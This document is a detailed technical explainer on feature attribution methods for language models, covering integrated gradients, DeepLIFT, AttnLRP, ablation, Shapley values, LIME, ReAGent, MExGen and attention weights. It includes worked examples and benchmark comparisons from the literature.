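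DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), avoids the path by comparing each unit's activation on the real input with its activation on a reference input. Going backwards through the network, it replaces each local gradient with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the saturated example, the output changes by 1 while x changes by 2, so the ratio is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as with integrated gradients. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass to compute it.

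It pays for this speed by depending on how a network carries out a computation. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input:

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. It lacks the property that Sundararajan and colleagues called implementation invariance and treated as a basic requirement.

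Implementation invariance, completeness and a few other conditions together single out integrated gradients among methods that follow one path from baseline to input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that the method still depends on assumptions, because each such proof is limited to a class of methods chosen in advance. Methods can disagree even on a function as simple as min(x₁, x₂), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, since x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, while Shapley values give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves called the preference between these two answers somewhat subjective.

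| Method | Baseline | Gradient computations per generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | None | 1 |
| Input × gradient | None to set | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | One reference | 1 |
| GradientSHAP | A set of baselines | One per sample |
| Integrated gradients | One | One per step |
| Discretized integrated gradients | One | One per step, plus a search for nearby words |
| Sequential integrated gradients | One | One per step for every input token |

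These are the seven gradient methods in Inseq.

### Aggregating over embedding dimensions

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, and a method gives token A the raw scores (3, −3) and token B the raw scores (1, 1). The most obvious way to get one number per token is to add up its scores. Another is to take the L2 norm, which is the length of the vector, or the square root of the sum of the squared scores.

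| Token | Raw scores | Sum | L2 norm | L2 norm, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −3) | 0 | 4.24 | 0.75 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.25 |

With the sum, B gets all the credit and A gets none. With the L2 norm, A is three times as important as B.

Inseq used the sum until version 0.3.3, which made the L2 norm the default for gradient methods. That version also divides the norms by their total at each step, so that each generated token's scores add up to one. The release notes give two reasons: a 2022 study by Bastings and colleagues had found that this kind of aggregation reflected transformers' behaviour well, and positive shares are easier to read. Ecco also uses the L2 norm by default. For Captum, Miglani and colleagues say that scores can be aggregated across embedding dimensions but don't name the function. Users can rule out the L2 norm if any token score is negative, because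 an L2 norm can't be.

The L2 norm removes signs, so the reduced scores no longer satisfy completeness. If A and B were scored with integrated gradients, their raw scores would sum to 2, the true change in the target function. Their L2 norms would sum to 5.66, which doesn't correspond to anything in the model's output. Running hundreds of steps to make the scores add up correctly is therefore partly wasted if an L2 norm follows, although the extra steps still make the individual raw scores more accurate.

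The loss of signs also affects the scores for the Dutch translation of "The teacher loses her job". Inseq's default L2 norm makes every score in that table positive, so the 0.21 that "her" received for the wrong pronoun *zijn* does not show whether the model used "her" as evidence for *zijn*, or whether "her" counted against *zijn* and was outweighed.

The sum also has weaknesses. For input × gradient, it estimates the effect of shrinking the token's embedding towards zero. Token A's sum of 0 means that shrinking its embedding would have no immediate effect, but moving it in another direction could have a large one. For saliency, the sum has no useful meaning, but the L2 norm does. Liu and colleagues prove that this norm, the length of the gradient, is the largest first-order change in f that a small shift of fixed size in the embedding can cause.

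This justification doesn't extend to input × gradient. Suppose A and B both have the embedding (1, 1), and their gradients are (3, −3) and (1, 1), which produces the raw scores in the table. If we rotate the coordinate axes by 45 degrees and have the model rotate them back before its first layer, its output stays the same for every prompt. The embeddings become (1.41, 0), A's gradient lies entirely along the second axis, and B's lies entirely along the first. The L2 norms of the new products are 0 for A and 2 for B, which reverses their ranking, while the sums are still 0 and 2. An L2 norm of input × gradient therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes, and so does an L2 norm of integrated gradients. The sum of the products doesn't depend on that choice, and neither does the L2 norm of a plain gradient.

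A sensible default would be to aggregate saliency scores with the L2 norm and to sum the scores from methods that estimate contributions. Inseq's aggregators support both, and it's worth comparing the results before drawing conclusions from a ranking.

### Words, sentences and shares of one

Many words consist of several tokens. Sarti and colleagues give the example of "Explanation", which a tokenizer might split into "Expl" and "anation". They describe how Inseq's aggregators first merge the two tokens' sets of scores into one set for the word, and then reduce the scores across the embedding dimensions to a single number.

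Merging a word's tokens before or after reducing their scores to one number gives the same result for sums, but not always for the L2 norm. If "Expl" has the scores (1, 1) and "anation" has (1, −1), adding the tokens first gives (2, 0), with a norm of 2. Taking each norm first and then adding gives 2.83. Adding up positive scores tends to give higher totals to words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces, while averaging can understate the score of a word whose meaning depends on one piece. For Turkish occupations of more than one token, such as *bilim insanı* ("scientist"), Sarti and colleagues used only the first token's score. The same issues arise when users combine word scores into sentence scores, since longer sentences have more words to add up.

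Normalizing the scores at each step to sum to one hides how strongly the prompt affected the prediction. Two tokens with L2 norms of 4.24 and 1.41 get shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and so do two tokens with norms of 0.0424 and 0.0141. A heat map colours both pairs identically, even though in the second case the model might have written the same word whatever the prompt contained. Users can recover some of this information by printing the generated token's probability next to the scores, or by looking at the scores before normalization.

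An input's share also depends on which other inputs receive scores. When earlier output counts as input, each generated token takes part of the total, so a prompt word's share tends to fall as the text grows, even if its raw score stays the same. A table may also leave out inputs that received part of the total. In the first row of the Dutch example, the shares of the five English words add up to 0.57. If that row was normalized to one, the other 0.43 went to inputs missing from the table, presumably the special tokens that mark the language and the end of the sentence.

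Inseq can subtract the normalized scores for "he" from those for "she". A negative result means that the input token had a smaller share for "she" than for "he", not that it lowered the probability of "she".

### Integrated gradients on recent models

Liu and colleagues found that on Llama 3.2, the path from a zero baseline distorts the scores from integrated gradients. In one example, the model predicts that a person is "liberal", and the most informative word in the prompt is "Columbia". The L2 norm of the plain gradient highlighted that word, but integrated gradients obscured it by giving disproportionately high scores to the first tokens of the prompt.

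Liu and colleagues plotted the gradients at several points along the path to find the cause. About 1% of the way from the baseline, where the prompt is almost a row of zeros, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest positions, falling off roughly exponentially through the text. They attribute this to attention sinks, which are early positions that receive attention regardless of their content. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. Because integrated gradients averages over the whole path, the large gradients from the near-zero prompts dominated the result. Completeness still holds, so the scores have the right total, but the model's behaviour on inputs unlike any text determines how that total is divided.

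Liu and colleagues propose three scores, the Jacobian Scopes, which take one backward pass. They start from the model's final hidden state, the vector it converts into logits, and compute how far a small change in each token's embedding can push that vector in a chosen direction. Each scope uses a different direction.

- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the target token's logit. This is the same as saliency on the logit with an L2 norm, so Inseq users can already compute it.
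- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change alters the whole output distribution the most. It doesn't need a target token, which suits steps where many continuations are reasonable.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction in which the hidden state already points. Moving along it makes the distribution sharper or flatter, so the scores show which tokens control the model's confidence.

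They compared these with input × gradient and 20-step integrated gradients on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The task in one dataset was to guess the last word of a story passage, and in the other it was to translate German into English. For 1,000 passages from each dataset, they replaced the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the correct token's log-probability fell on average.

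Integrated gradients did clearly worse than input × gradient in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. On story passages with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, the fall was 0.69 for integrated gradients and 1.12 for input × gradient. The two were within 0.01 of each other in five combinations. Integrated gradients did clearly better only on translation with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, where it also outperformed all three scopes. The best scope significantly outperformed the better of the two older methods in ten combinations.

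In a second run, which replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, integrated gradients still trailed on both Llama models. But on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, the scores on story passages went from 0.69 versus 1.56 to 0.81 versus 0.80, and the one clear win on the larger Gemma model disappeared. The evidence against integrated gradients is therefore solid for Llama 3.2 and weak for Gemma 3. On Qwen2.5, the method took about 20 times as much computation for the same result. Liu and colleagues reduced both older methods' scores with the L2 norm, so their results apply directly to Inseq's default settings but don't show how signed sums would have performed.

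### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output logit and passes it backwards through the network as "relevance". Each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions for transformers applied these rules only inside the attention part and skipped the feed-forward part. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the remaining operations:

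- A linear layer divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the result.
- An activation function that acts on one value at a time passes relevance through unchanged.
- When two quantities are multiplied, as when attention weights multiply the vectors they select, each factor gets half.
- Normalization layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size, also pass relevance through unchanged.
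- Softmax inside the attention part gets a rule based on a linear approximation. An earlier variant had stopped the relevance there.

Input × gradient double-counts the output when two values are multiplied. If a = 2 and b = 3, then ab = 6, but a and b each get a score of 6, so the total is twice the output. AttnLRP gives each factor a score of 3. In a normalization layer, by contrast, a plain linear approximation with typical settings assigns more than 99% of the relevance to a constant term, so almost none reaches the tokens.

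In practice, the method is input × gradient with a modified backward pass, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes. It needs no baseline input or integration steps. A memory-saving version takes two forward passes and one backward pass regardless of prompt length, whereas removing tokens one at a time takes a forward pass for each token.

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on several models. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they replaced tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area means the scores better separated important tokens from unimportant ones. For Mixtral and Flan-T5, they used questions with a known answer passage and checked how often the highest-scoring token fell inside the answer.

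| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Input × gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Earlier LRP variant | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
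| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP had the best result in every column, tying for first in the last one. Its lead over input × gradient on Llama 2 is too large to be explained by details of the test. The comparison with integrated gradients is less certain, because it used 20 steps, the fewest that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended and well below what they used for translation. The two answer columns measure plausibility, since a model can rely on words outside the answer passage.

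AttnLRP also lacks implementation invariance, as the halving rule shows. Suppose a network outputs the product abc = 8. If it multiplies a and b first, c gets a relevance of 4 and the other two get 2 each. If it multiplies b and c first, a gets 4. Both orders give the same output for every input but different scores. AttnLRP thus violates one of the main axioms for integrated gradients, yet it can still outperform integrated gradients in experiments.

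None of the three libraries includes AttnLRP. Achtibat and colleagues distribute it in their own library, LXT, which also supports vision models. Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP for their contrastive analysis of benchmark failures. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied it to prompts that ask a model to write optimization algorithms. They found that example code in the prompt and the instructions about it had the strongest influence on the code the model wrote.

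Their procedure involved the same kinds of choices as the gradient methods. AttnLRP's scores are signed and have no fixed range, so Huang and colleagues took their absolute values, normalized them for each output token and averaged them over all the tokens of generated code. They also left out special tokens and earlier output. The resulting scores rank the parts of a prompt by how much they mattered on average, but no longer show whether a part made the generated code more likely or less likely.

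## Removing or replacing parts of the prompt

Perturbation methods, unlike gradient methods, make changes that a person can read, such as deleting "lawyer" from the prompt or replacing it with "doctor". Perturbation methods differ from one another in how many parts of the prompt they change at once and in what they put in place of the removed text.

### Feature ablation

Feature ablation replaces one part of the prompt at a time with its baseline. If f(X) is the target function for the full prompt, the score of part i is

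φᵢ = f(X) − f(X without i).

A positive score means removing the part made the output less probable. The method needs d + 1 model calls for d parts. Researchers also call this method occlusion, erasure or leave-one-out.

Ablation can miss a part that the model uses if another part supplies the same information. Captum's Llama 2 tutorial describes a model that predicts golf as a hobby if a person is either a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. Let f be 1 when the model predicts golf and 0 otherwise. If the prompt contains both clues, removing either one leaves f at 1 because the other remains, so each scores 0. Removing both would change f to 0.

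### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payout among the players who earned it. Here the players are the parts of the prompt and the payout is the target function. The score of part i averages the effect of adding it to every possible set S of other parts:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)], with the sum running over all sets S that do not contain i.

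In f(S), the parts in S are present and all others have their baseline values. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average effect of adding part i, taken over every order in which the parts can be added one by one.

The golf example has two orderings. If "lawyer" comes first, it raises f from 0 to 1 and the city adds nothing. If the city comes first, it raises f from 0 to 1 and "lawyer" adds nothing. Averaging each clue's contribution over the two orderings gives 0.5.

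| How the model uses the clues | Ablation scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Either clue is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both clues are needed | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Ablation scores are useful for predicting the effect of a single edit. Here, the occupation's score of 0 correctly predicts that deleting it won't stop the model from guessing golf. Shapley values are better for finding everything the model might be relying on, since they give credit to both clues. But they are 0.5 and 0.5 in both rows of the table, so they don't show whether deleting one clue would change the answer. In this example, computing both kinds of score would show whether it would.

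Shapley values also add up to f(X) minus the value of f for a prompt in which every part is set to its baseline. Integrated gradients have the same property, called completeness. The ablation scores in the table add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other, although f changes by 1 in both.

### LIME, Kernel SHAP and the number of model calls

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes random combinations of parts, records f for each altered prompt, and fits a linear model to the results:

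f ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing.

The weights w₁ to w_d are the attribution scores. The user can make the fit depend more on altered prompts that are closer to the original, which can change the scores. In the golf example, counting all four possible prompts equally in the fit gives each clue a score of 0.5. Using only the prompts with at most one clue missing gives each clue a score of 0, as ablation does.

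Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME whose settings make the fitted weights approximate Shapley values. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that Kernel SHAP concentrates on very small and very large sets of parts, where the effect of a single part is easiest to see. Under the sampling rule in Captum's *KernelShap* documentation, samples from a five-part prompt would keep one part 30% of the time, two parts 20%, three parts 20% and four parts 30%.

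| Method | Model calls for d parts | 3 parts | 18 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | d + 1 | 4 | 19 |
| Exact Shapley values, every set once | 2ᵈ | 8 | 262,144 |
| Exact Shapley values in Captum | d × d! + 1 | 19 | Over 10¹⁷ |
| Shapley sampling in Captum, default | 25d + 1 | 76 | 451 |
| LIME and Kernel SHAP | Set by the user | | |

Captum runs through every ordering of the parts instead of every set, so its documentation recommends the exact version only for fewer than seven parts. The sampling version draws 25 random orderings by default. Its estimates are unbiased, but they vary from run to run.

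The function signature for Kernel SHAP in Captum sets a default of 25 samples, although the text below it gives 50. Neither is enough for a prompt of 18 tokens, because the method would have to estimate 18 weights from only 25 or 50 samples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest about ten samples per part for a similar regression, which would be about 180 for this prompt.

*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids the exponential computation by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour model, whose exact Shapley values can be computed quickly. These values explain the original model only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

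### Captum's templates

Users of Captum's template interface supply a sentence with gaps, such as "{} lives in {}, {} and is a {}. {} personal interests include", and a list of values to fill them, such as "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His". According to Captum's *Utilities* documentation, the library represents these values as a list of ones. The attribution method changes some of the ones to zeros, and the template turns the result back into text.

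For example, if the baselines are "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her", the list 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 produces the prompt "Dave lives in Seattle, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include".

If the user supplies no baselines, Captum replaces a removed part with an empty string. The prompt without "Dave" then begins "lives in Palm Coast", with no subject. When the parts are individual tokens, the default replacement is token number 0, which the documentation describes as a common choice for unknown words. But in GPT-2's vocabulary, token 0 is the exclamation mark, so a user who keeps the default would measure the effect of replacing each token with "!".

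With a single baseline, each score compares the original text with only one alternative. If a model gives lawyers and doctors the same probability of playing golf, "lawyer" will score about 0 against "doctor", although it might score highly against "plumber". To cover more alternatives, the user can give Captum a list of baselines for each part, and it will draw from them at random. The tutorial lists four pairs of name and pronoun, two cities with their states, and five occupations, which make 40 combinations, and averages the scores over three trials.

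The tutorial also groups parts that belong together. The name and pronoun get the group number 0, the city and state get 1, and the occupation gets 2. Parts with the same number change together, which prevents prompts such as "Seattle, FL", and they receive one score. Grouping also reduces five parts to three, so Captum's exact Shapley method needs 19 calls instead of 601. But a single score for "Palm Coast, FL" doesn't show whether the city or the state mattered.

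### Golf, hiking and cooking

Miglani and colleagues scored five parts of the prompt, including the city and the occupation, for the output "playing golf, hiking, and cooking."

| Part of the prompt | Golf | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

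"Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models" describes the scores as effects on the model's probability, but no part of the prompt can raise a probability by 1.08, so the scores must be on another scale, presumably log-probability, which is Captum's default. A score of 1.08 would then mean that "Palm Coast" made golf about 2.9 times as probable. Together, "Dave" and "His" would roughly double the probability of golf and halve that of cooking. The hiking scores apply to a text that already contains "playing golf", so they don't show how likely the model would be to name hiking first.

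Miglani and colleagues suggest that the scores for "Dave" and "His" may reflect a biased association. Their published code makes the scores harder to interpret because it draws either "Sarah" and "Her" or "John" and "His" as replacements, so it often compares Dave with another man. It also varies the name and pronoun separately, which produces prompts where "Dave" is followed by "Her", and it can pair Seattle with Massachusetts. The score for "Dave" therefore combines the effect of gender with the effects of swapping one man's name for another and of making sentences inconsistent.

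Changing a name or pronoun in a single prompt can show that the model's output depends on it in that sentence. It can't show how common or large the effect is across other names, occupations and wordings, or whether the model would treat people differently in a decision that matters. "Dave" may also suggest an age or a nationality, not only a gender. A study of gender bias would need many pairs of names in many sentences, with everything else held constant. It could then compare the probabilities directly and use attribution to look for other words to vary.

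### Few-shot examples

The parts of a template can be much longer than a word. Miglani and colleagues asked a model whether a film review was positive or negative, and treated four worked examples in the prompt as the parts to score. The review said that the writer "really liked" a film with a "captivating plot". These are the examples' Shapley values for the answer "Positive":

| Example in the prompt | Its label | Shapley value |
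|---|---|---|
| "The movie was ok, the actors weren't great" | Negative | −0.04 |
| "I loved it, it was an amazing story!" | Positive | −0.28 |
| "Total waste of time!!" | Negative | −0.21 |
| "Won't recommend" | Negative | −0.04 |

All four examples lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer, and the positive example lowered it most. The values add up to −0.56. If they are log-probabilities, the answer was a little over half as probable with all four examples as with none.

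The examples may not cause all of this. The published code adds a heading, "Here are some examples of movie reviews…", whenever the prompt contains at least one example. Each example comes first in a quarter of the orderings, so its Shapley value includes a quarter of the heading's effect. If the heading lowered the log-probability by 0.16, that would account for the entire scores of the two weakest examples. Keeping the heading in every version of the prompt would remove this problem.

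### The out-of-distribution problem

When an attribution method deletes "Dave", the prompt loses a fact about the person and also becomes ungrammatical. The output may change for either reason. Most altered prompts are out-of-distribution (unlike the text the model learned from), and the score doesn't show how much of the change in output is due to this.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that such scores mislead people about what the model has learned, even though they correctly reflect how the deletion changed its output. They imagine a classifier that learned the sentiment of single words. An attribution method scores a word by replacing it with a "mask" token, which never appeared in the classifier's training examples. The classifier's response to that token depends largely on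 settings such as its random starting weights. Every score then includes this arbitrary response, although a reader would expect the score to reflect only what the classifier learned from data.

Hase and colleagues also compared five methods of removing tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa text classifiers. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each method, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. The two best options were a mask token and an attention mask, which stops the model from attending to the removed positions. BERT's accuracy on film reviews was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Averaging over replacement words generated by another model was often more than 10 points worse than the best option.

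The last result could reflect misleading replacements as well as unnatural ones, since both lower accuracy. If a generator turns "a good film" into "a bad film", the sentence is natural, but the classifier's answer will still change. The result therefore doesn't prove that generated words make stranger inputs than blanks.

Their remedy is to train the model on altered inputs. Adding a copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed raised accuracy on such inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on normal inputs by an average of 0.7 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing tokens. This is practical for a small classifier, but someone who wants to explain an existing language model usually can't retrain it, and if they did, the scores would describe the retrained model.

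Mask tokens are also less suitable for text generators, because most of these models did not see many masks in training. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) masks "green" in "He is a green hand" and describes the result as free of out-of-distribution artifacts. That would be plausible for a model trained on many such masks.

### Natural replacements

Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that fit the sentence but don't test whether they produce more faithful scores than deletion.

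In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested input marginalization, an automated way of replacing words, on text classifiers. BERT suggests words for a gap, and the method averages the classifier's output over the suggestions. In four tests chosen to avoid favouring either approach, they found no evidence that these natural replacements were better than deleting the word.

When BERT chooses the replacement for a word, it often suggests the word that was already there. Across three datasets, its top suggestion was the original word 49% to 65% of the time. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", it gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Replacing "hot" with "hot" changes nothing, so the word scores almost 0 however much the classifier relies on it. The score stayed near 0 even when Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's final layer. Captum's hand-picked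 replacements avoid this problem because they differ from the original text, as when "Seattle" replaces "Palm Coast".

The other reason is that deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, compared with 16 to 26 points for LIME's altered texts, which lack about half their words. When Pham and colleagues filled LIME's gaps with BERT's suggestions, LIME's scores did slightly but consistently better in tests that retrained the classifier without the top-scoring words. However, the scores did not agree better with the words that people had marked as important. Natural replacements therefore seem more worthwhile for LIME and Shapley values, which remove many parts at once, than for ablating single words.

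*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by how much including it raises the probability of the response. It derives the probability without the token from the model's next-token predictions, which avoids having to choose a replacement.

### ReAGent

ReAGent, short for Recursive Attribution Generator, applies natural replacements to text generation. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use RoBERTa, which learned to fill in missing words, to propose them. For each generated token, the method works as follows:

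1. Give every token in the context a random score.
2. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. Stop if the generated token is still among the model's three most probable candidates.
3. Otherwise, restore the original text and pick 30% of its tokens at random.
4. Replace these tokens with RoBERTa's predictions and compute Δp, the fall in the generated token's probability.
5. Add log((1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)) to the running score of each replaced token, and subtract the same amount from all the others.
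6. Apply softmax to make the scores positive and add up to 1, then return to step 2.

If the replacements lower the probability from 0.6 to 0.1, then Δp is 0.5. The scores of the replaced tokens rise by 1.10, and those of the other tokens fall by 1.10. A single round can't show which replaced token mattered, but over many random selections, important tokens gain more than they lose. Because ReAGent replaces several tokens at once, it can also detect redundant clues that ablation would miss. Zhao and Shan average the scores from three runs.

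The final scores are harder to interpret than a Shapley value. The running scores accumulate from round to round, and softmax exaggerates the gaps between them, so a token with a score of 0.6 didn't necessarily have twice the effect of one with 0.3. The stopping rule can also end a run while the scores are still random if the model can predict the next token from almost any 30% of the context.

Zhao and Shan found ReAGent more faithful overall than seven other methods, but their results give less support for using natural replacements in particular. They also tried replacing words with random tokens, and the table gives the average number of rounds and two faithfulness scores for each option. Soft-NC measures how much the output changes when the test damages high-scoring tokens most, and Soft-NS measures how close the output stays to the original when the test preserves those tokens. Higher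 is better for both.

| Model | Rounds, RoBERTa | Rounds, random | Soft-NC, RoBERTa | Soft-NC, random | Soft-NS, RoBERTa | Soft-NS, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 354M | 244 | 4,041 | 2.27 | 5.58 | 2.36 | 1.95 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 239 | 4,379 | 5.11 | 8.17 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 364 | 3,126 | 2.74 | 6.91 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| OPT, 350M | 108 | 3,776 | 3.14 | 3.95 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| OPT, 1.3B | 265 | 4,291 | 4.66 | 7.51 | 0.81 | 1.14 |
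| OPT, 6.7B | 259 | 4,878 | 7.49 | 9.43 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Random tokens had a higher Soft-NC than RoBERTa's replacements for all six models and a slightly higher Soft-NS for four. They also needed 9 to 35 times as many rounds, so the clear benefit of RoBERTa's replacements is speed. Some of the random tokens' advantage may come from the extra rounds, which give the scores more time to separate. The tests also create odd inputs of their own by setting parts of token embeddings to zero.

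Even with RoBERTa, ReAGent needs many model calls. Each round takes about two calls to the model being explained, so one run of 244 rounds takes nearly 500 calls for each generated token, compared with 37 for ablating a 36-token context. ReAGent has been part of Inseq since version 0.6.0, whose release notes recommend it for avoiding the odd inputs that occlusion creates when it replaces embeddings with zeros.

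### Larger units first with MExGen

MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, reduces the number of altered versions needed for long inputs by starting with larger units. It first scores whole sentences, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words and scores everything again. For a text of 20 sentences with 20 words each, ablating every word separately takes 400 altered versions. With MExGen, ablating each sentence takes 20. Splitting the top three into words then leaves 17 sentences and 60 words to ablate, which takes another 77, for a total of 97.

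Deleting a whole sentence often leaves grammatical text, unlike deleting a word. But in its second stage, MExGen still replaces individual phrases or words with a mask token or a language model's suggestions, so it doesn't entirely avoid the out-of-distribution problem.

MExGen can use three methods whose computation grows in proportion to the number of units: leave-one-out; C-LIME, a version of LIME that removes only a few units at a time; and L-SHAP, which computes Shapley values using only nearby units. The restrictions in C-LIME and L-SHAP make them miss some redundant information, as ablation does. If two sentences far apart in an article each contain the answer, L-SHAP never removes both at once and gives each a score of about 0. MExGen might then never split either sentence into smaller units.

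Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summarization and question answering. They removed the highest-scoring text first, up to 20% of tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change in output. A larger area is better, but the scale differs between models. PartitionSHAP, the default text method in the SHAP library, groups tokens into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score.

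| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

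C-LIME and L-SHAP both beat PartitionSHAP in every row, though sometimes only slightly. Leave-one-out beat PartitionSHAP in three rows, which suggests that much of the gain on those tasks came from dividing the text into sensible units. For DistilBart on XSUM, C-LIME also beat Captum's version of LIME when both used the same units, so its sampling scheme seems to help too. Because the test and all these methods work by removing text, the test may favor them over methods that don't.

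MExGen also works when a service returns only text, without probabilities, by measuring how similar the new answer is to the original. Of the similarity measures tested, BERTScore, which compares two texts using BERT's embeddings, gave results closest to those from log-probabilities. If the service samples its answers, the same altered prompt can get a different score each time. *llmSHAP* (2025) found that storing one answer per prompt and reusing it preserves the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values, but makes the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers makes the scores more stable, but they may no longer add up to the total change.

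In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, more people judged C-LIME to be faithful than judged L-SHAP to be. They had no significant preference between heat maps that coloured only whole sentences and ones that also coloured phrases, so the first stage alone, which takes less computation, may be enough for some users.

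## Attention weights and value zeroing

Unlike gradient and perturbation scores, attention weights need no extra computation. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head turns the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to i, and softmax turns the results into weights:

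aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d), with the sum running over all positions m up to i.

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The head's output at position i is Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, an average of the value vectors weighted by aᵢⱼ. The layer then adds the outputs of all heads to the vector already at position i, a step called a residual connection.

An attention weight measures how much a head reads from a position. Suppose a head at the end of "The manager went home because" puts a weight of 0.6 on "manager" and the model then writes "he". Although the weights are positive and sum to one, this doesn't mean that "manager" accounts for 60% of the choice. The weight would also be 0.6 in an explanation of "she", because the model computes the logits of both pronouns from the same final vector. Attention weights therefore can't provide a contrastive explanation, and they have no sign to separate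 evidence for a token from evidence against it.

### Inseq's attention scores

The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 144 attention weights for every pair of positions. Inseq's `attention` method reduces these to one. By default, it averages all the heads of the final layer, according to the notes for version 0.3.3 collected by Ecosyste.ms. Users can select other heads and layers, and can take the maximum instead of the average. One example in the notes averages the first five layers and then takes the largest weight among four heads.

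These settings can reverse a ranking. Suppose one of 12 heads gives the word "lawyer" a weight of 0.84 and the other 11 give it 0, while all 12 give "Dave" a weight of 0.10. Averaging over the heads ranks "Dave" above "lawyer" (0.10 to 0.07), but taking the maximum ranks "lawyer" first (0.84 to 0.10).

Since Inseq 0.6.0, the method has read all its weights from the last generation step, which saves time. According to the release notes, it can no longer report each token's probability in the same call. Users have to get those from a second call with a placeholder method, `dummy`.

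### Why a large weight can mislead

A weight says nothing about the size of the value vector it multiplies. Suppose a head reads from two tokens:

| Token | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 |

Token A has nine times the weight of token B, but B contributes more than five times as much to the head's output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the length in the last column instead of the weight. It also reported that, for frequent tokens, larger weights tended to go with shorter value vectors.

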